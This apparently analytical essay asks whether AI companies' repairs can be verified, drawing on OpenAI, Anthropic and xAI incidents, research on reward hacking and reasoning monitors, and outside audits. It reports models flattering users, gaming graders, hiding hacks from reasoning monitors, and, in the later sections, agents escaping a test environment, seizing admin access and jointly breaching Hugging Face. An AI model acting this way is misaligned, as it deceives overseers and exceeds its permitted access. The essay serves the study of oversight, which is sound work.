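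Adding more users to the trial probably wouldn't have helped. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test.

The correction was fast. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, staff could see that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the harm, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

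A rollback is a fairly safe repair because people have already used the earlier version for some time. But OpenAI staff had worried about sycophancy before the April update, so the earlier version may have had a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI described that version's answers as "more balanced" but gave no measurement.

As corrective action, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over a behaviour problem even if the A/B test looked good. These changes address the decision that let the faulty version out, so they matter more than the rollback. OpenAI announced them only four days after the rollback began, when it couldn't yet know whether they would work.

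### Anthropic: a month to correct a routing error

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the software that runs Claude, not in the model's parameters. One began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

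Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. It deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. A more obvious fault, which put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, started on 25 August and lasted eight days.

The routing error was common enough to find. By the 3/n rule, about 375 independent requests without a misrouted one would have been enough to rule out a rate of 0.8%. But degraded answers were hard to recognise. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the company's benchmarks didn't show the problem. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, some users had repeated trouble while others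 saw nothing unusual.

An earlier fix exposed the remaining fault. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, corrected it and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong results, and without the workaround, those results reached users.

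This example suggests that careful diagnosis is not always enough. The engineers correctly explained an error and took corrective action, but the system still got worse.

The final repair was more convincing. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and its engineers could test the operation directly with a short program that reproduced the bug. They suspected the bug had also affected Sonnet 4 but never managed to reproduce it there, and a test that doesn't show an error is weak evidence when nobody can produce that error at will. They reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

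Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records on 12 September that the company had deployed mitigations and saw no ongoing problems. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, although the routing fix had not yet fully reached Amazon's Bedrock platform. Five days without observed problems would be weak evidence by themselves that the fixes had worked, because the routing error had gone on for about three weeks before Anthropic started investigating. Anthropic had also developed evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones and planned to run them continuously on live systems, but it didn't publish their results with its account of the incident.

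### xAI: the wrong instructions, three times

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers questions on the social network X. Its failures in 2025 are a better test of whether problems return after a fix, because xAI corrected Grok three times in about five months.

In February, Grok briefly left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI engineering lead blamed an employee who had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. The company reversed the change once users pointed it out.

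On 14 May somebody changed the system prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed this too, and the problem was gone within hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* explains. xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts so that, as IT-Online reports, the public could comment on every change. It also said it would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't say what the new checks were or who had made the change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

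Less than eight weeks later, on the night of 7 July, an update brought discarded instructions back into use, and Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company then removed the old code and reworked the system around it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported at the time that xAI had also started deleting posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it.

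Whether this was the same error depends on how broadly one defines it. xAI could fairly call July a new fault, because a software update caused it, whereas in February and May a person changed the prompt. But in all three cases, the model received instructions that nobody had properly reviewed. The checks announced in May applied to employees who edit the prompt, and wouldn't necessarily stop other code from adding text. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to look for similar cases after a failure. If xAI had searched in May for every way instructions could reach Grok, it might have found the discarded instructions.

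xAI and its owner also gave different diagnoses. The company traced the July failure to code unrelated to Grok's language model, according to NDTV's *We deeply apologise*. On 12 July, however, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to be much better, as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports. Both explanations could be partly right. Old instructions may have set off tendencies that the model had picked up in training, in which case deleting the instructions took away the trigger and left the tendencies.

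xAI published its *Grok 4 model card* (2025) six weeks after the failure. The card covers tests of Grok 4 for potential for abuse, "concerning propensities" and dangerous capabilities, both in the consumer app and through the interface for business customers. Such tests could reveal a bad tendency in the model, but they wouldn't necessarily run the code that assembles instructions for the bot on X, where xAI had located the fault.

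### What the companies published about their fixes

| Step | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, August and September 2025 | xAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Two days after the rollout finished | About three weeks before an investigation, for the routing error | Within 16 hours |
| Report | Public explanation within a week | Public log and a detailed technical account | Public apology and a short explanation |
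| Contain | New system prompt the same night | Little separate from the repairs | Replies paused, posts deleted |
| Diagnose | An early assessment that blamed combined changes in training | Causes found in the code, with some doubt about Sonnet 4 | Discarded instructions, though Musk also blamed the model |
| Repair | Return to the previous version | New routing, reversed changes and an exact method for choosing tokens | Old code removed and the system reworked |
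| Verify | No published figures | No visible problems for five days; new tests, but no published results | No published figures that are known |

The companies did most of the first five steps, some of them quickly. The evidence for verification is weaker. The accounts mostly show that a company installed a fix, not whether the fix worked, just as the 98.8% figure for recalled Teslas counts the cars that received an update.

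OpenAI could have published better evidence with fairly little effort by asking the old and new versions the same 1,000 questions, each containing a mistaken belief, and counting how often each version agreed with the user. Repeating the test after each of the next few updates would have shown whether sycophancy was returning. Anthropic could have published error rates from its new evaluations for each platform. Neither company had to publish such figures, and doing so might have given critics something to quote, but without them an outsider can't tell whether a fix has lasted or the problem just hasn't been reported again yet.

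These cases also can't show how often faults recur after a fix. People know about them because they went badly enough to make the news, while companies presumably fix many other faults unnoticed by outsiders.

### When the check is also the training target

The A/B test of GPT-4o went wrong partly because it overlapped with training. Google has looked at the same problem more closely. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. To estimate what happens when training acts on the reasoning directly, Google analysed an existing training run that had done this. The misbehaviour was reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a high score. For instance, a model asked to write a program might make it pass the grader's tests without solving the problem.

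Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose main passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention them less often.

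If those features track the true number of hacks, there would be 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent hacks, which are invisible to anyone reading the reasoning, would rise from 112 to about 459. A team that counted suspicious words would have reported that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though both total and silent hacks had increased.

A model can reduce a penalty on a visible sign of misbehaviour by misbehaving less or by showing the sign less. Training favours whichever is easier to learn, so once a team has trained against a sign, a fall in that sign is poor evidence that the fix worked. The team needs another measure that was not used in training. Google had one because it could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning. The second measure also has to stay out of later training, or it will become unreliable in the same way.

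The hospital's chatbot could have this problem even if it doesn't write out its reasoning. Suppose the provider trains it to get fewer corrections from nurses. Corrections may fall because it learns to take better histories, or because it learns to write summaries that sound complete, so nurses have less reason to ask again. The provider could tell which happened by comparing a random sample of summaries with patients' charts, as long as it hadn't used those comparisons for training.

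Leaving a model's reasoning unpenalised may not be enough to keep cheating visible in it. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments in which researchers penalised models for mentioning in their final output that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their written reasoning (chain of thought, or "CoT"), though they were not penalised for the reasoning itself. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a related effect in larger open models. The researchers added a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. The models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

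Developers also have trouble keeping reasoning out of training even when they intend to. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had previously noticed a smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the smaller error. The Alignment Forum version, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, counts at least two independent incidents and argues that they significantly reduce confidence in the reasoning as a guide to the model's intentions.

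This looks like correction without enough corrective action, as with Grok's repeated failures. A company finds only one of the two routes to an error. The damage is harder to see than Grok's posts, though, because the error weakens one of the tools developers would use to check later repairs.

### Retraining, and what clean data can do

Retraining does sometimes work. Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid trained models in the company's real coding environments in 2025, and the models that learned to hack also began to misbehave more broadly, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises three remedies that worked in that study:

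- preventing the hacks in the first place
- safety training on a wide variety of tasks
- "inoculation prompting", which explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model associates it with the request and doesn't do it otherwise

A later attempt to reproduce the study used open models of up to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to hack, but the broader misbehaviour appeared in only some models and runs. This inconsistency makes fixes harder to test. If a fault appears in only half of training runs, a useless fix tested on a single run will look successful half the time.

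There is also newer evidence that inoculation can leave a fault that ordinary tests won't find. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 970 examples of gaming a grader, all under an inoculation prompt. Its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with harmless answers under an ordinary prompt, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary prompt didn't change, so a team that tested only ordinary conversations would have missed the increase.

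A simpler experiment in the same paper helps to explain why clean data made things worse. The researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, all for requests from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other prompts they tested.

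In the first dataset, the name and the task of listing numbers always occurred together. Training could link the German influence to the task, so it didn't appear in ordinary conversation. The added lists had the same task without that influence, which left the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model based on this explanation. They found the same pattern in a small image classifier, so it isn't limited to language models.

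This matters for correction because adding good examples is an obvious response to bad training data. A provider might test a batch of data alone, find no harm and approve it, then bring out a hidden fault by adding clean data in a later repair. The results don't show that this is common, since the models were small and the researchers designed the data to produce the effect. The effect also depended on a distinctive feature that was present in the bad examples and missing from the clean ones. Adding unrelated training data weakened the fault but didn't fully remove it.

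A hospital should test a repaired chatbot both in normal use and under the conditions in which it originally failed. For example, if the chatbot omitted allergies only for patients who arrived by ambulance, error-free results for patients in the waiting room wouldn't show that the repair had lasted.

### Which repairs deserve more credit

The evidence is thin, but it differs enough between types of repair to be useful.

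| Type of repair | What the evidence suggests | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing faulty code | Most likely to hold, especially if engineers can reproduce the error | The old code may have been hiding another fault |
| Rolling back an update | Reliably removes what the update added | The earlier version's faults return |
| Changing the instructions | Quick, and useful for containing harm | Musk's attempt with Grok didn't solve the problem |
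| Penalising visible signs of an error | Can shift the error out of sight | The same signal can no longer verify the repair |
| Inoculation prompting | Worked in one major study | The fault can remain under prompts that resemble the training |
| Adding clean data | Can help or harm, depending on the rest of the data | Testing each batch separately can miss the harm |
| New checks and monitoring teams | Largely untested in public | Similar failures returned at xAI and Anthropic |

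An assessor who gives a provider credit for past repairs should therefore ask what kind of repairs they were. In the earlier example, 19 of the provider's last 20 repairs had held, which gave a 91% chance that the next one would hold. Suppose that 15 of the 20 were rollbacks or changes to ordinary code, all of which held, and the other five were done by retraining, of which four held. The same rule then gives a 94% chance that the next rollback or code change will hold, but only 71% for the next retraining. If the allergy fault needs retraining, the relevant figure for the hospital is 71%, which is a rough estimate because it is based on only five cases.

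## Can outsiders check that an error was corrected?

A record of lasting repairs can reduce how much new evidence a hospital needs, but only if the hospital can trust the record. A supplier's private list gives nobody outside the company a reason for confidence, even if every entry is true. Some advocates of counting corrections accept the supplier's own documents as evidence of diligence, while critics want someone independent to examine the repairs.

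Outsiders can retest a random sample of repairs instead of all of them. Suppose the chatbot's provider says that 19 of its last 20 repairs have held, and the hospital retests five of those 19 at random. If nine of the 19 had failed, the hospital would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one failed repair. If five had failed, the chance would be about 83%. These figures assume that a retest always exposes a failed repair, which is optimistic for rare errors. The hospital also has to choose the sample itself and have access to the current chatbot. When an error happens inside an AI company, outsiders usually can't choose the sample or access the system.

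### A repair that lasted less than two days

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. OpenAI later described the errors and repairs in unusual detail in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

The first signs came weeks earlier, in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to the evaluation responsible, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

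According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but another succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the service came online. Anyone who had relied on the three failed attempts as a test would have wrongly concluded that the repair worked.

The engineers had repaired a service, but the models still behaved as before. The leaders of the response didn't yet understand how the agents had been working together, although other staff had seen signs of it. Quality managers would say that OpenAI had made a correction but hadn't removed the cause.

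The break-in at Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it independently and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence that its own models were involved on 20 July and told the public the next day. OpenAI also informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

### OpenAI's plan and its evidence

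On 26 August OpenAI published a plan covering security, monitoring, model training and incident response, some of which was already in force. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false, they should pause the activity.

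The 30-minute rule is a good example of corrective action because it targets the kind of decision that let the evaluation continue in June. OpenAI was still developing other parts of the plan, including a way to stop evaluations across the company and a framework for deciding which behaviours staff must escalate. It had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

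OpenAI gave some evidence that its safeguards would have helped. In a new test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the same instructions and surrounding software as the versions customers use. This is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of runs or failures behind the ratio. About 700 agents took part in the break-in, so a hundredfold reduction might still leave seven, though seven agents could help each other less than 700 could.

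OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, this result resembles replaying the ten failed chatbot interviews after a fix. It shows that the monitor can recognise the last incident, but OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

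In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection. A monitor may recognise misbehaviour in one record but fail to produce useful alerts across millions of them. OpenAI could answer this objection by publishing how many serious cases its monitors miss and how many false alarms they raise each day.

The repair also involves retraining. OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment, and that the models rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI therefore plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. An outsider with access to a new model could test whether this worked by giving it impossible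 tasks and counting how often it stops.

OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the repairs. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. OpenAI also worked with JFrog, which develops the software behind the compromised service, to reproduce the vulnerabilities and validate patches. JFrog's work is the clearest case of an outside organisation checking a repair, but the repair was to ordinary software, not the models.

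### The outside review did not test the fixes

OpenAI also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's plan. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

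The review covered only the models' behaviour. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. The review explicitly excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. Their review therefore can't support a claim that OpenAI corrected the error, though it helps establish what the error was.

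OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It could redact any non-public information, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. It allowed the researchers to publish only 30 direct excerpts of the models' reasoning, though their private report had more than 100. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

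The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had lied.

Their conclusions also depended on what OpenAI supplied. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them a much broader one for the last visit. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said their understanding of the agents' overall aims then changed greatly (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). This is a good reason to let outsiders choose their own sample of repairs.

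Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting respected researchers and accept that there may have been legitimate reasons for the limits. But they object that the company responsible for the incident chose the investigators, decided what they saw and will decide what to do next. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* calls some measures in the action plan sound but criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost none of the models' reasoning and no reasoning from employees. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the specific prompt it gave the agents.

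OpenAI's defenders can reply that it didn't have to invite anyone. METR praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and sharing more data on request, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A company also has good reasons to keep security details from potential attackers, and the six-day period was short partly because people wanted answers quickly.

But the arrangement was voluntary, and the researchers wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who depends on future invitations has a reason to be gentle, and readers can't easily tell how much difference that made.

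### What a root cause investigation would need

Shortly before its review began, METR called for a more thorough process, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would also assess whether planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. The table compares this proposal with the review that followed.

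| What METR wants in a full investigation | What the August review had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Full transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
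| A judgement on the planned countermeasures | Outside the agreed questions |

The first row matters most for verification. To show that a repair removed a behaviour, a tester needs to reproduce it in the old model and then fail to reproduce it in the new one. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was sensible containment, and because OpenAI kept the parameters, an investigator could still run the model later under strict controls.

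METR also suggests retraining a model without certain training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be strong evidence about the cause, but it could be very expensive for a large model. A full investigation might take weeks or months, and the company might release a successor before it is finished. METR therefore proposes publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. The August review did this reasonably well, but it needs a second stage that examines the repairs.

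### The Commission asks what changed

The European Commission's questions relate more directly to the repairs. It was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in August the Commission sent leading developers its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

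In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which would directly affect OpenAI's plan because it relies heavily on monitoring models' reasoning.

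*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and could open formal proceedings that month, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

A company can answer these questions about correction by describing its changes without showing that they work. To verify the changes, the Commission would have to use its stronger powers. JURIST reports that officials can seek technical records, examine how models work, question staff and order changes. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked for much the same, including the capacity to check providers' claims about their evaluation results. Even if the Commission uses these powers, the public may learn little, because companies are likely to ask for confidentiality.

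The Act may not fully cover unreleased models, which matters here because OpenAI was using the models internally and never released the main one. Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable, but Küsters argues that the exemption for testing before release probably covers it. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that nobody is sure what this means when a model escapes from a test. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was already available in Europe. Rules on post-deployment monitoring have a similar gap because they usually start when a product enters real use, and Hugging Face had never deployed the model that did most of the damage.

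### Assessors inside the companies

Since the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up longer-lasting arrangements with outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models.

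| Arrangement | What outsiders can examine | Who publishes | What the company can do before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July and August review | Seven agreed questions, over dates OpenAI set | METR, with Redwood Research | Redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic and METR, October | Much of what an employee could see | METR | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
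| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November | An agreed scope for each assessor | Each assessor | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, so its terms with METR aren't its general policy.

Assessors who are already inside a company could verify repairs much better than a team that arrives after an incident. They could measure how often a fault occurs before a fix, then repeat the test afterwards and again three months later. They could also test procedures. To check OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, an assessor could plant 20 realistic alerts without warning and see whether responders paused the work each time. Even if they did so all 20 times, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, but the test would provide far stronger evidence than a written promise.

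OpenAI's assessors can run such tests only if the scope each has agreed allows it. The right to request delays also matters. A delay is reasonable while a dangerous flaw is unfixed, because a report could help attackers use it. But if a company releases a new model every few months, results published after a long delay could describe a model nobody uses any more. Redactions are easier to accept, as long as assessors can always publish which version they tested, how many times they tested it, how often it failed and whether the company chose the test.

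Unlike the bank examiners Anthropic compares them to, METR and the other assessors work under agreements with the companies they assess. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and banks can't opt out of their examinations. Jackson and Ford report that METR's Ajeya Cotra, after working on the August review, argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering to bring in investigators or share data. The new agreements make outside access more regular, but they are still voluntary.

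### What public databases record about repairs

Most people will never have access to an AI company's systems, so they depend on public records. The AI Incident Database had collected 6,173 reports in eight years by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at NIST's workshop on incident management. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it, so the database is useful for learning what has gone wrong. But a member of the public who reports a failure usually can't know how the company responded.

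The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that describes incidents in short AI-written summaries. It has at least three entries on the Hugging Face incident:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) has one sentence on the repair: "Both companies have reinforced safeguards."
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) has a summary that describes the harm but no repair.
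- OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) mentions a two-week halt, more security and stricter monitoring.

None of these summaries mentions a test of the fixes. Someone who read only the first would reasonably think the problem was over, although the investigation had barely begun when that summary appeared.

Counting entries doesn't show whether repairs work either. As with MAUDE, readers also need to know how much people used the system. McGregor and colleagues propose tracking changes in use and changes in harm separately, to show whether a technology is getting safer per mile or per conversation. McGregor also warns that accident data are politically difficult to collect, because companies need the data to improve their products but may face liability for what the data reveal.

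A common format for incident reports might help outsiders check corrections. ISO/IEC 25870, a planned standard for reporting AI incidents, builds on an OECD framework with 29 data elements. Its working draft has 36, according to Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. They fall into five categories: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, analysis of the incident, and "other". The largest category describes the harm. No category is specifically for repairs, although the analysis category could include some information about them.

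The draft defines incidents broadly, including near misses and harm at any stage of a system's life, so an accident during internal testing could count. But it won't determine who must report an incident, when or to whom, or who should run the database. ISO aims to publish the final version in October 2027, which leaves time to add a few elements on correction. The most useful would be the versions before and after the repair, the test, the number of trials and failures, the date of the latest retest and who carried it out. Companies could leave these blank in a first report and fill them in later, and readers could see which were still blank a year after the incident.

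*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a mandatory repository, under US federal oversight, of first-hand incident reports that can be validated and investigated. Engineers could also report failures anonymously. The paper suggests linking the reports to public registers of AI systems to make it easier to follow a system through later updates and failures. The proposal would require time and money from companies and the government. A company might still describe its repair as vaguely as the law allowed, but an investigator could ask for the test results behind the description.

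### Letting the people who find flaws retest them

Outsiders can also find flaws before they cause an incident. Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that general-purpose AI needs a system for reporting flaws like the one developed for software security. They propose standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes at AI companies that give good-faith research legal protection, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone a flaw may affect. Sharing reports matters because several products may use the same model, and different models can have the same weakness.

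This approach could also help outsiders verify a correction. A researcher might find that the hospital's chatbot leaves out a penicillin allergy when patients use an old brand name. When the provider announces a fix, the researcher can run the same interviews on the new version and publish the result without access to the provider's records. The provider could train the chatbot on those interviews, so the researcher should withhold some and write new ones with different drugs and wording.

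Companies reasonably worry that such programmes will produce many wrong or trivial reports, and that publishing a dangerous flaw too early could help people exploit it. Security researchers usually give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish. An AI company may need longer when the repair involves retraining, but an open-ended delay would leave users exposed without knowing it.

Flaw disclosure works only for systems that outsiders can use. It would suit the hospital's chatbot well, and it could reveal whether a released OpenAI model still takes dangerous shortcuts. But outside researchers can't retest a model that OpenAI hasn't released, so the public depends on assessors the company lets in or regulators who can demand access.
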